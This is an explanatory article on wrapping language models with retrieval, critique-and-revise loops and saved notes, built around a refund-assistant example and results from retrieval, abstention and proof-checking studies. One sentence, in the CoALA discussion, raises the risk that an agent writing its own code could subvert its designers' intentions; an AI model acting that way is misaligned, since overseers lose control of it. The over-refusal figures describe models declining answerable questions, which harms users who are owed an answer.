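# Wrapping a language model in retrieval, self-critique and self-written notes: how to do it, and how far it makes behaviour more reliable

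## What a wrapper adds to a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. A wrapper is an ordinary program that controls what text the model receives, how often it is called and what happens to its output. Wrappers commonly use three techniques. With retrieval, the wrapper looks up material and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. In a critique loop, it calls the model again to criticise and revise a draft. With self-written notes, it saves text the model has produced and supplies it again later. None of these techniques changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Builders hope the techniques will make the whole system more reliable than the model alone. They sometimes succeed, but a second pass or an old note sometimes makes the results worse.

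### Text in, text out

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on wrappers, defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context can include images or video, but everything that follows needs only text. The function is usually not deterministic, so the same context can produce different outputs.

A function of this kind keeps nothing between calls, so a program makes a conversation seem continuous to the user by sending the whole exchange again each time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless in this sense by default. OpenAI offers an alternative, described in its *conversation state* guide, in which the company stores earlier responses (for 30 days by default) and the program sends only a reference to them. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input, because the model has to process it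 again.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text in one call. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *context windows* describes the standard case, in which every message and reply stays in the window. Use therefore grows linearly with the number of turns, and the history and the next reply must fit in the same window. One edition of that page gives the capacity as 200,000 tokens, roughly a long book, though the figure depends on the model.

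A model can draw only on its weights and the text in the current call. If a shop changed its refund rules last week, the new rules cannot be in the weights of a model trained last year, so the model will answer without them unless a program adds them to the text in the call.

### The program that fills the window

That program goes by several names. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" came into use for what a builder assembles before the model runs, such as instructions and tool descriptions, while "harness" increasingly covers the whole layer around the model. Some authors distinguish the two, but a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents, so the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and "wrapper" covers both.

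*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose, which is to give the model, at every step, "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading". This is hard to achieve, mainly because someone or something has to judge in advance what will mislead the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* lists the decisions involved, including what the model receives, where the program stores its state, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failure and when it may stop.

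A minimal wrapper that makes all of these decisions fits into eleven lines of pseudocode:

```
 1  function decide(request):
 2      items = search(policy, past_cases, notes, request)
 3      draft = model(TASK + items + request)
 4      repeat at most 3 times:
 5          report = model(CHECK + items + request + draft)
 6          if report == "no issue":
 7              note = model(NOTE + items + request + draft)
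 8              add note to notes
 9              return draft
10          draft = model(REVISE + items + request + draft + report)
11      return hand_to_person(request, draft)
```

The words in capitals stand for the builder's fixed instructions, and the plus sign joins pieces of text. Each `model` is a separate call to the same wrapped model, with only the text inside the brackets as input. If the first draft passes its check, the wrapper makes three calls, one to write the draft, one to check it and one to write the note. If no draft passes, it makes seven calls, and a person then receives the request and the last revision, which has not been checked.

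*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model does all the reasoning and the harness does not second-guess its outputs. The code above barely respects that division. The program makes no judgement about refunds itself, but it does make a second model call with instructions to find fault with the first call's output.

Many current wrappers don't fix the order of steps in advance. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles the context and calls the model. If the model requests a tool, such as a web search or a file operation, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When the context passes a length threshold, the program compacts it. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of requesting a tool. This design can handle tasks whose steps nobody could list beforehand. The eleven-line version,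 with its fixed order, is easier to inspect and has a known maximum cost.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses this code to decide whether it may grant a customer's refund request. Its written policy has four rules:

1. The shop refunds an unused item within 30 days of delivery.
2. The shop refunds a faulty item within 90 days of delivery if the customer sends a photograph of the fault.
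3. The shop does not refund clearance items unless they are faulty.
4. A member of staff decides any refund above £200.

A customer writes that a £35 kettle delivered 41 days ago leaks from the base, and attaches a photograph. The search in line 2 returns rules 1 and 2 and a past case in which the shop refused to take back an unused toaster after 45 days. These are the candidate items, which are pieces of text the model may use or ignore.

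In line 3 the model drafts a refusal because 41 days is more than 30. The draft follows the past case, which resembles the request on the surface. The check in line 5 flags that the draft applied rule 1 although the customer describes a fault, which brings the request under rule 2. Line 10 changes the refusal to an approval, and the second check finds no issue. The model then writes a note, "A request after day 30 can still qualify if the item is faulty and the customer sent a photograph". The program saves the note, and the customer gets the refund. The whole process takes five calls to the model.

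The repair depended on line 2. If the search had missed rule 2, the model would have checked the draft against the same incomplete items it used to write it, and would probably have returned a confident "no issue". The note also leaves out the 90-day limit, so if a later search returned the note without the rule, the model could approve a refund in month six.

### Where "cognitive architecture" comes from

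Researchers often describe programs like this one in vocabulary that comes from production systems, which are much older than language models. A production system is a program made of rules of the form "if X is true, do Y". It keeps its current facts in a store called working memory, and an interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match those facts and carries out their actions.

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used systems based on this idea. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour, and describes it as a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence. Besides working memory, Soar has a procedural memory for skills, a semantic memory for facts and an episodic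 memory for past experiences. These modules are fixed. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) specifies that in architectures of this type, learning can change what the modules hold but not how they connect.

Soar acts by choosing among operators, which are possible actions or steps of reasoning. Laird's example is a program that builds a tower of blocks. One rule proposes moving any clear block from a stack to the table. Another rejects the proposal if the block already belongs to the tower. A fixed procedure weighs the resulting preferences and selects an operator, and further rules carry it out. If no rule proposes an operator, the preferences conflict, or the same operator stays selected without progress, Soar registers an impasse and opens a subproblem to resolve it.

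*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to language models. Its framework, CoALA, starts from a similarity between a language model and a production system. Both rewrite one string into another, but the model's rule is implicit in its weights and its output is probabilistic. The framework places four kinds of memory around the model.

Working memory is a data structure that persists across calls and holds what the current decision needs, such as the request and the draft. The program builds each call's input from some part of it, so it is not the same as the context window. Episodic memory holds records of earlier decisions. Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world, and Sumers and colleagues count a searchable collection of documents as read-only semantic memory. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the wrapper's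 code. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent write to procedural memory than to episodic or semantic memory, because new code can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

CoALA sorts actions by where they take effect. External actions affect the outside world, such as moving a robot, sending a customer a message or calling a website through a program. Internal actions work on memory, by retrieval (reading from long-term memory), reasoning (processing the contents of working memory with the model) or learning (writing to long-term memory). The agent chooses actions in a decision cycle. It proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, and either executes one or rejects them all and proposes again. Few of the early systems that Sumers and colleagues examined use the whole cycle. SayCan, a kitchen robot, evaluates a fixed list of 551 skills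 and proposes nothing new. ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions such as lookups, proposes a single action and executes it without evaluating it.

The refund assistant fits the framework as follows.

| Lines | What happens | CoALA term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Search of policy, past cases and notes | Retrieval from semantic memory (policy, notes) and episodic memory (past cases) |
| 3 | First draft | Reasoning; proposal |
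| 5–6 | Check and test for "no issue" | Reasoning; evaluation and selection |
| 10 | Revision | Rejection and a new proposal |
| 7–8 | Writing and saving a note | Reasoning, then learning |
| 9, 11 | Answer to the customer, or transfer to a person | External action |

### Where the likeness to minds stops

The vocabulary is useful for comparing designs, but it implies more than the code does. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten of the older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and forty-two more specialised modern systems. They found that the same label can refer to very different mechanisms. A "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of executable skills. In ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture and the one with more emphasis on modelling human cognition,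 a stored fact's level of activation affects how long it takes to retrieve. A searchable store may supply the same past information without this effect.

Fan and Lan grade each correspondence on a scale from conceptual resemblance alone, such as the label "reflection", up to control that changes with experience. Saving text earns the top grade only if it changes how the system later chooses or acts. By that standard, line 8 of the refund code achieves little on its own. Fan and Lan assigned the grades using their own judgement, without an independent second coder, and do not claim that the older mechanisms would improve performance.

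Two of Soar's mechanisms have no counterpart in the eleven lines. First, Soar detects a lack of knowledge by applying a fixed test to its preferences. A language model returns fluent text whether or not it had the facts it needed, so the wrapper has to prompt it for a report on the draft, and that report has the same problem. Second, Soar withdraws a proposal as soon as the conditions behind it cease to hold, whereas a mistaken sentence in a draft or note stays until the program removes it.

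The term "self-critique" can mislead in a similar way. A person who reconsiders a decision may remember how they reached it, but the call in line 5 receives the draft as text and has no access to the computation that produced it. Some writers still use the phrase "cognitive architecture" for wrapped models, including Seth Herd in an argument about their alignment with human intentions.

### What counts as reliable

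Claims about what a wrapper adds are usually comparisons with the "base model", a term with two meanings. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* and many similar papers, it means the model inside the wrapper, which has typically been trained extensively to follow instructions. Elsewhere it means a model that has had only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If told to check a draft, such a model may just continue the text with more instructions. Calling the model inside the wrapper the "wrapped model" avoids the ambiguity.

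The comparison also depends on the standard of success, which here is reliability. A reliable system behaves acceptably across repeated and varied attempts, not just in its best result. If the refund assistant decides a certain kind of request correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right is 99.97 per cent. That one success may be enough for a demonstration, but customers need consistently correct decisions, and the chance that all five are right is 33 per cent.

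Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across identical runs, robustness when conditions vary, predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety, in the narrow sense of how bad the failures are. To measure consistency of outcome, they estimate each task's success rate *p* from repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. One that fails every time scores 1, because the score measures only whether the outcomes match each other. An assistant that refused every refund would be fully consistent, so the definition needs the word "acceptable".

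They applied their measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and also with five rewordings of its instructions. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Most models coped well when the testers deliberately made tools fail, but many had trouble when only the wording of the instructions changed. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

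The shop has to decide for itself which results are acceptable, preferably before it sees any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the test runs and reporting each measure separately, so that a good average doesn't hide a serious failure. How strict the minimum should be depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. They tested each benchmark with only one wrapper and warn that others could produce quite different profiles, so their figures are weak evidence of how much retrieval, a critique loop or notes would raise or lower reliability.

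## Retrieving candidate items before the model answers

Line 2 of the refund code is a single call to a search function, but such a call usually involves several steps. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described the basic design and named it RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and trained the two together. Most wrappers today leave the model's weights unchanged and change only its input.

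### From a document to a shortlist

The builder first splits the material into pieces. Lewis and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into 100-word chunks, which gave them 21 million chunks in total. Short pieces save room in the context window, but a cut in the wrong place can change the meaning. If the cut separates "The shop does not refund clearance items" from "unless they are faulty", the search may return a stricter rule than the shop wrote.

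An embedding model, which is a smaller model than the one that answers, then turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. Its training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The pipeline in *The Distracting Effect*, by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), uses 768 numbers per passage. The program stores these vectors in advance. When a request arrives, it computes a vector for the request too and ranks the pieces by cosine similarity:

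cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Here **q** is the request's vector and **d** is a piece's vector. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with invented two-number vectors, a request at (1, 2) scores 0.99 against a rule at (2, 3) and 0.71 against a rule at (3, 1). Lewis and colleagues used only the top of the fraction, which gives the same ranking if all the vectors have the same length.

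The embedding model has to encode the pieces before any request exists, so it never processes a request and a piece together. A reranker takes the best pieces from the first search, processes each one alongside the request and scores the pair. This is too slow for millions of pieces but fast enough for a few; Amiraz and colleagues reranked the top 20. The program then puts the best *k* pieces into the prompt.

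The best system of Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer to 44.5 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The best model in their comparison that answered from its weights alone reached 36.6 per cent, although it had 11 billion weights to their answer-writing model's 400 million.

### What changes when the items are in view

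Retrieval puts the wording of the rules in the model's input, so the model has to pick the passage that applies to the case rather than reproduce the rule from its weights. The shop can then change the assistant's behaviour by editing a document, and an assessor can see which text the model had.

The shortlist can also stop the model from giving an answer it would otherwise have got right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. It abstained in all 147 cases. With no passages, it answered 83.7 per cent correctly, about six points more than with the passages that an ordinary search returned. The comparison is imperfect, because the run without passages needed a different instruction and the questions concerned famous people and things, unlike a shop's private rules, which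 no model has in its weights.

How much the shortlist helps depends on the kind of items in it. The refund assistant needs some plain facts, such as the kettle's delivery date. An exact lookup by order number is the right tool for these, because a similarity search could return the record of another customer's kettle.

Rules are harder to retrieve, because a rule applies when its conditions hold, whether or not it resembles the request. Suppose a customer writes that a £260 coffee machine leaks. Rule 4, which sends refunds above £200 to a member of staff, mentions neither coffee machines nor faults and could rank below a dozen past cases about leaks. It is better to include a four-rule policy in full in every prompt and use retrieval for collections too large to fit, such as thousands of past cases.

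A worked case shows how somebody applied a rule, which helps when the rule is vague, but the model may copy the outcome of a case that is only superficially similar, as it did with the toaster. Wrappers can also retrieve a list of actions the model could take. If the list includes "approve" and "refuse" but not "ask for a photograph", the model will wrongly approve or refuse a customer who forgot the photograph. Wrappers can also retrieve the model's own notes or rules about its conduct.

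### How many items to show

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right item, but it also contains more wrong ones. The invented figures in this table show how the two effects can cancel out.

| Invented figures | *k* = 5 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right item is in the shortlist | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy when it is | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy when it is not | 30% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 77.5% |
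| Wrong, right item missing | 14% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, right item present | 8% | 19% |

Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78 for the short list and 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.775 for the long one. The long list would be more accurate overall if accuracy with the right item present stayed above about 80.5 per cent. The last two rows matter more to a builder than the totals, because most of the errors at *k* = 5 need a better search, while nearly all of those at *k* = 20 need fewer distracting items or a better reader.

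Amiraz and colleagues found that putting highly distracting passages next to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models of 3 to 70 billion weights. They measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by the probability that a model answers from it when told to abstain if the passage holds no answer, and counted a probability above 0.8 as highly distracting. In one example, the correct passage linked a Willie Nelson song to the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage described a link to *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, and a small model gave that film as its answer.

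They also found that reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage a good reranker ranks highly looks very much like an answer. Reranking may still be worthwhile because it also moves the right passage up the list, but the irrelevant passages that remain can still mislead the model.

Added documents appear to reduce newer models' accuracy less. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents, adding either look-alike documents or random ones of about the same length. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3 per cent with the source document alone, 74.8 per cent with four random documents added and 70.7 per cent with four look-alikes. For that model, the difference between look-alikes and random documents was statistically significant in the pooled results from tests with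 two and four added documents. With four added documents, look-alikes lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score slightly less than random documents did. Effects of this size are easy to miss in a small test, but they still matter to a shop that handles thousands of requests.

Long inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when they contain nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed filler between a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy dropped by 24.2 per cent. Blank space as filler also lowered accuracy in many tests, though results for the closed models varied a lot. At that length, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini gained 6. These are older models, so the size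 of the effect may not carry over to newer ones, but the remedy Du and colleagues propose is simple enough to try anyway. The wrapper asks the model to copy out the relevant evidence, then puts that extract directly before the question in a new, shorter prompt. This improved GPT-4o by up to 4 per cent on a test of long inputs.

### When the retrieved text is not enough

A similarity search always returns its top *k* pieces, even if nothing in the collection answers the question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, distinguish three ways the results can be inadequate. They may lack support for one part of the question, stay on topic without containing an answer, or spread the answer over several pieces, none of them sufficient alone. The third is a problem only if the wrapper judges each piece separately.

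Telling the model to decline when the documents lack the answer works poorly, at least with small models. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence was insufficient. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of the questions without sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B, among the most cautious, answered 40.7 per cent of these, but it also refused 27.0 per cent of the questions it had the evidence for.

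These results seem to conflict with the earlier one, where the model abstained all 147 times. The most likely explanation is that plainly off-topic text is easier to reject than a near miss, which has the right names and the wrong facts. This is a guess, because the models and prompts also differed. *CLADE* (2026) examines the related problem of passages that narrow an answer down without settling it, which can lead a model to guess instead of abstaining. Tests should use near misses. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 99.3 per cent of the time when the unanswerable ones were unrelated to the passage, but only 57.3 per cent of the time, close to chance, when somebody had written them about the same passage.

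Larger models have also shown this problem. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved text and 52 per cent with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Some of that drop is intended, since the retrieved text supplies answers, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Both models date from 2024, and none of the experiments here measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 abstain.

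A blanket rule to refuse whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would block many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models were right 35 to 62 per cent of the time despite insufficient context, sometimes because they combined partial information from the text with knowledge stored in their weights. They got better results by combining a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence and abstaining below a threshold, which raised the proportion of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 per cent. The blanket rule may still be right for refunds, because an approval based on no retrieved rule is hard to defend even if it is correct.

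The sufficiency check can be a separate call. *S2G-RAG* (2026) prompts a model to judge only from the retrieved text, not from what it already knows, and to list the missing items, which the wrapper can then search for. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer that runs before the answering model. It ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7 per cent of pairs, against 78.4 per cent for a frontier model asked directly. Either method leaves a fair number of errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that many questions also need a mixed response. For example, if a customer asks whether the kettle qualifies and when the money will arrive, the four rules cover only the first part.

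Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false. Last year's refund policy is an example, and the definition of sufficiency that Joren and colleagues use deliberately allows for such cases. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five passages at a time. Weakening the evidence while leaving the question answerable lowered exact matches among answered questions only from 56.9 to 54.9 per cent, but the instructions to abstain failed when the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu on which models also answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. A shop shouldn't rely on the model to catch expired policies, because its program can remove them before the search begins.

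### Letting the model run the search

In the refund code, the program searches once, using the customer's own words as the query. The model could instead decide whether to search, what to search for and when it has enough. *Self-RAG* (2023), an early version of this approach, trained a model to produce special tokens along with its text. These mark whether it should retrieve, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the sentence just written. That training changes the model's weights, so Self-RAG is more than a wrapper. Corrective RAG, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, adds a separate evaluator that grades each retrieved document and searches the web if none is good enough.

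Current systems mostly rely on the wrapped model's general ability to use tools. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about what is missing, writes a query and reads the passages, repeating these steps until it judges the information sufficient. For the kettle, a first search on the customer's words might return rule 1 and the toaster case. A model that picked out the word "leaks" could then search for "faulty item" and find rule 2.

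The search tool can be simple. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, used BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Their model has one tool to search, one to browse further down the results and one to read a document. A search fetches up to 1,000 documents but shows excerpts from only five. When 70 per cent of the five-minute limit has passed, the program blocks the tools and tells the model to answer.

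Hsu and colleagues tested this on *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 had previously scored 58.3 per cent with a basic BM25 tool and 73.0 per cent with an embedding search. In the new design, with tuned BM25, it scored 74.6 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1 per cent. They ran their design only with BM25, so their results don't show how much an embedding search would add. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that better retrievers raise accuracy and reduce the number of searches.

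More searching doesn't necessarily produce better answers. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six models on the same benchmark with identical tools. The best, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1 per cent of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, while the worst, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0 per cent correctly with a median of 33. Between 77.5 and 93.6 per cent of search steps found no new evidence, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as those that ended in a correct one. Liu and colleagues interpret the long runs mainly as a symptom of the model's failure to find the answer. They estimate that a cap of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92 per cent of each model's accuracy, assuming that stopping early would not change the answers. When several searches in a row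 find nothing new, a different query is probably better than another variation on the last one.

### Telling a failed search from a misread result

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model never received the right text or misused it. Liu and colleagues could separate the two because people had marked which documents in the collection contain enough to derive each answer. They call an error a retrieval gap if none of those documents ever appeared in the search results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6 to 64.1 per cent of the errors for five of the six models. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0 per cent of the errors were utilization gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Kimi overall, so nobody could have told from accuracy alone that the two needed different fixes.

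Some questions need several documents, and in 43.2 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps the search had returned only some of them, so those failures were partly due to the search. Nearly a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers differed from the reference mainly in format or small details, so the scoring method may have been too strict.

The log should also record what text the model saw. In Hsu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, searches returned 94.7 per cent of the evidence documents, but the model saw excerpts of only 73.6 per cent and opened or cited 58.9 per cent. A document ranked 400th counts as returned even if its text never entered the prompt. A builder who logged only the search results would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored that document.

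The most direct test is to bypass the search. Liu and colleagues pasted the marked documents straight into a prompt for GPT-4o, which answered 87.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The shop's staff can do the same by marking which rules and facts each test request needs. For every wrong decision, the program then reruns line 3 with only those items, several times because the output varies.

| Were the needed items in the original prompt? | Decision with only the needed items | Likely cause |
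|---|---|---|
| No | Right | The search missed them |
| Yes | Right | The other items, or the length, got in the way |
| Yes or no | Wrong | The model misapplies the rule, or the rule is unclear |

The first draft for the kettle probably belongs in the second row. The prompt contained Rule 2, but the model followed the toaster case instead, so retrieving more material would not have helped.

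## Prompting for criticism and revision

Lines 4 to 10 of the refund code are meant to catch mistakes that better retrieval would not prevent, such as the one in the first draft for the kettle. They follow the design in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which later work on revision often uses as a point of comparison.

### Draft, feedback, revision

As in the refund code, a single model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision, each under its own prompt. The program stops when the feedback contains an agreed signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments. If M is the model, *x* the task, *y*ₜ the current draft and *f*ₜ the feedback on it, each round consists of two calls:

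*f*ₜ = M(FEEDBACK + *x* + *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(REVISE + *x* + *y*₀ + *f*₀ + … + *y*ₜ + *f*ₜ)

The second call includes every earlier draft and the feedback on it, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Line 10 of the refund code supplies only the latest draft and report.

The feedback prompt contains a few worked examples, which Madaan and colleagues wrote to be specific (they point to the words at fault) and actionable (they propose a change). Specific feedback did better than generic feedback on all three tasks where they compared the two. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 when the prompt asked for a revision without any feedback. The scores were much closer when the task was to make programs run faster, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

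The gains also varied a great deal between tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | One draft | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of judges' preferences | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Share of judges' preferences | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
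| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two figures in the first row add up to 100 because the judges chose between the single draft and the revised one. They preferred the revision about three quarters of the time, but that doesn't mean three quarters of the replies were good. Some of the judges were people, and the rest of the judging was done by GPT-4.

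In mathematics the loop added 0.2 points for GPT-4 and nothing for GPT-3.5. The feedback was the weak part. ChatGPT solved 74.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, but its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

The results suggest that the loop works best when a fault is easy to see in the text, such as a concept missing from a sentence. A wrong step in a calculation is harder to notice because it looks much like a right one. A refund decision is more like the calculation, because a refusal under the wrong rule can read just as well as one under the right rule. The tone of the message to the customer is more like the conversation task, so a builder could reasonably expect the loop to help more there.

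Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the gains in writing. Madaan and colleagues compared the refined output with four separate drafts from ChatGPT, and people still preferred it to all four. Most of the benefit came early. On the task with the given concepts, the average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, then to 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third. In some tasks, a revision improved one quality and damaged another. For inventing acronyms, the model therefore scored each version on several qualities, and the program used those scores to select the output instead of always keeping the last version.

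The basic loop remains unreliable for reasoning, even with newer models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one round of it on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two sets of competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 34 to 36 per cent for GPT-4o but fell from 30 to 25 for GPT-4o-mini, from 73 to 70 for o3-mini and from 69 to 61 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from one type of puzzle, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose problem types on which earlier self-correction methods fail, so the averages probably overstate the harm for ordinary tasks.

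Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 mathematics and programming cases in which the loop had failed. The feedback suggested an inappropriate fix in 61 per cent of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6 per cent. The checking prompt is therefore the first thing for a builder to improve.

### A stricter loop for olympiad proofs

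Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, wrote a much more demanding checking prompt and built a longer process around it. They used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students. The contest has six problems worth seven marks each, and contestants must write full proofs. A correct final answer with a faulty argument earns little, so the contest is a good test of whether a checker can find hidden faults.

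The process has six steps, and the same model acts as solver and checker.

1. The model writes a first solution. The program repeats this step to obtain several starting points.
2. The model reviews its own solution and tries to improve it, before any formal check.
3. The model, now under the checking prompt, reads the solution step by step and writes a "bug report".
4. An optional review of the report removes findings that are mistaken.
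5. The model corrects the solution in the light of the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning before it answers, and proving even a trivial fact can take it a few thousand. Huang and Yang found that it almost always reached this limit in step 1 without finishing. Step 2 therefore calls the model again, which gives it another 32,768 tokens to continue from what it has already written. They saw a clear improvement at this point but give no figures for it.

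They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a low 0.1 because they expected more randomness to cause more errors. The model had no web search, code execution or other tools, so it could not look up a published solution, but it also had no external way to check a calculation.

The final five checks help when the checker misses a fault on one reading and finds it on the next, but they help less if it misses the same fault every time.

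### How the prompts divide the work

The checking prompt forbids the model to correct the errors or fill the gaps it finds, whereas the examples in *Self-Refine* propose a change. Huang and Yang did not compare the two styles, but bad suggested fixes were the most common cause of the failures that Madaan and colleagues counted, which is a reason to prefer the stricter prompt. A checker that is also trying to solve the problem may also fill in a missing step itself and then pass a draft that doesn't contain it.

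The checker must quote the phrase or equation where each problem occurs and classify the problem as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of the proof, for example through a miscalculation or an invalid inference. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the checker ignores everything that depends on the error but still examines independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest. One report can therefore cover the whole solution, whereas a checker that stopped at the first problem would need a new round for each one.

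The checker must also keep a log that justifies its verdict on every step, including the correct ones. Otherwise it could write "everything looks good" without examining anything. Having to give a reason for each of twenty steps makes it hard to avoid going through them, although the reasons can still be bad.

The solver doesn't have to accept the report. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where a referee may be wrong and the author can respond by making the argument clearer. If the model disagrees with a finding, they prompt it to reword the proof so that the misunderstanding doesn't recur. In their experience, most findings labelled critical errors did need some revision, even when they weren't critical, but some of the reported gaps were only slightly beyond trivial and no mathematician would have objected to them. A solver that accepted every finding might abandon a sound proof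 because of such a gap.

The prompt for the first solution allows partial results and tells the model not to guess or hide gaps. If the model has no complete solution, it must present only what it can prove, such as a key lemma, one fully settled case, or a bound without a proof that it can be reached. It must begin by stating whether its solution is complete. Without this option, demanding a complete proof would encourage the model to write something that only looks like one. For refunds, the equivalent is to let the model write "cannot decide without a photograph" in its draft.

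### Five problems out of six

Huang and Yang report that, with this process, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest. None solved the sixth. Their first experiments, with Gemini alone, included hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed the hints and still obtained solutions, but this took more computation.

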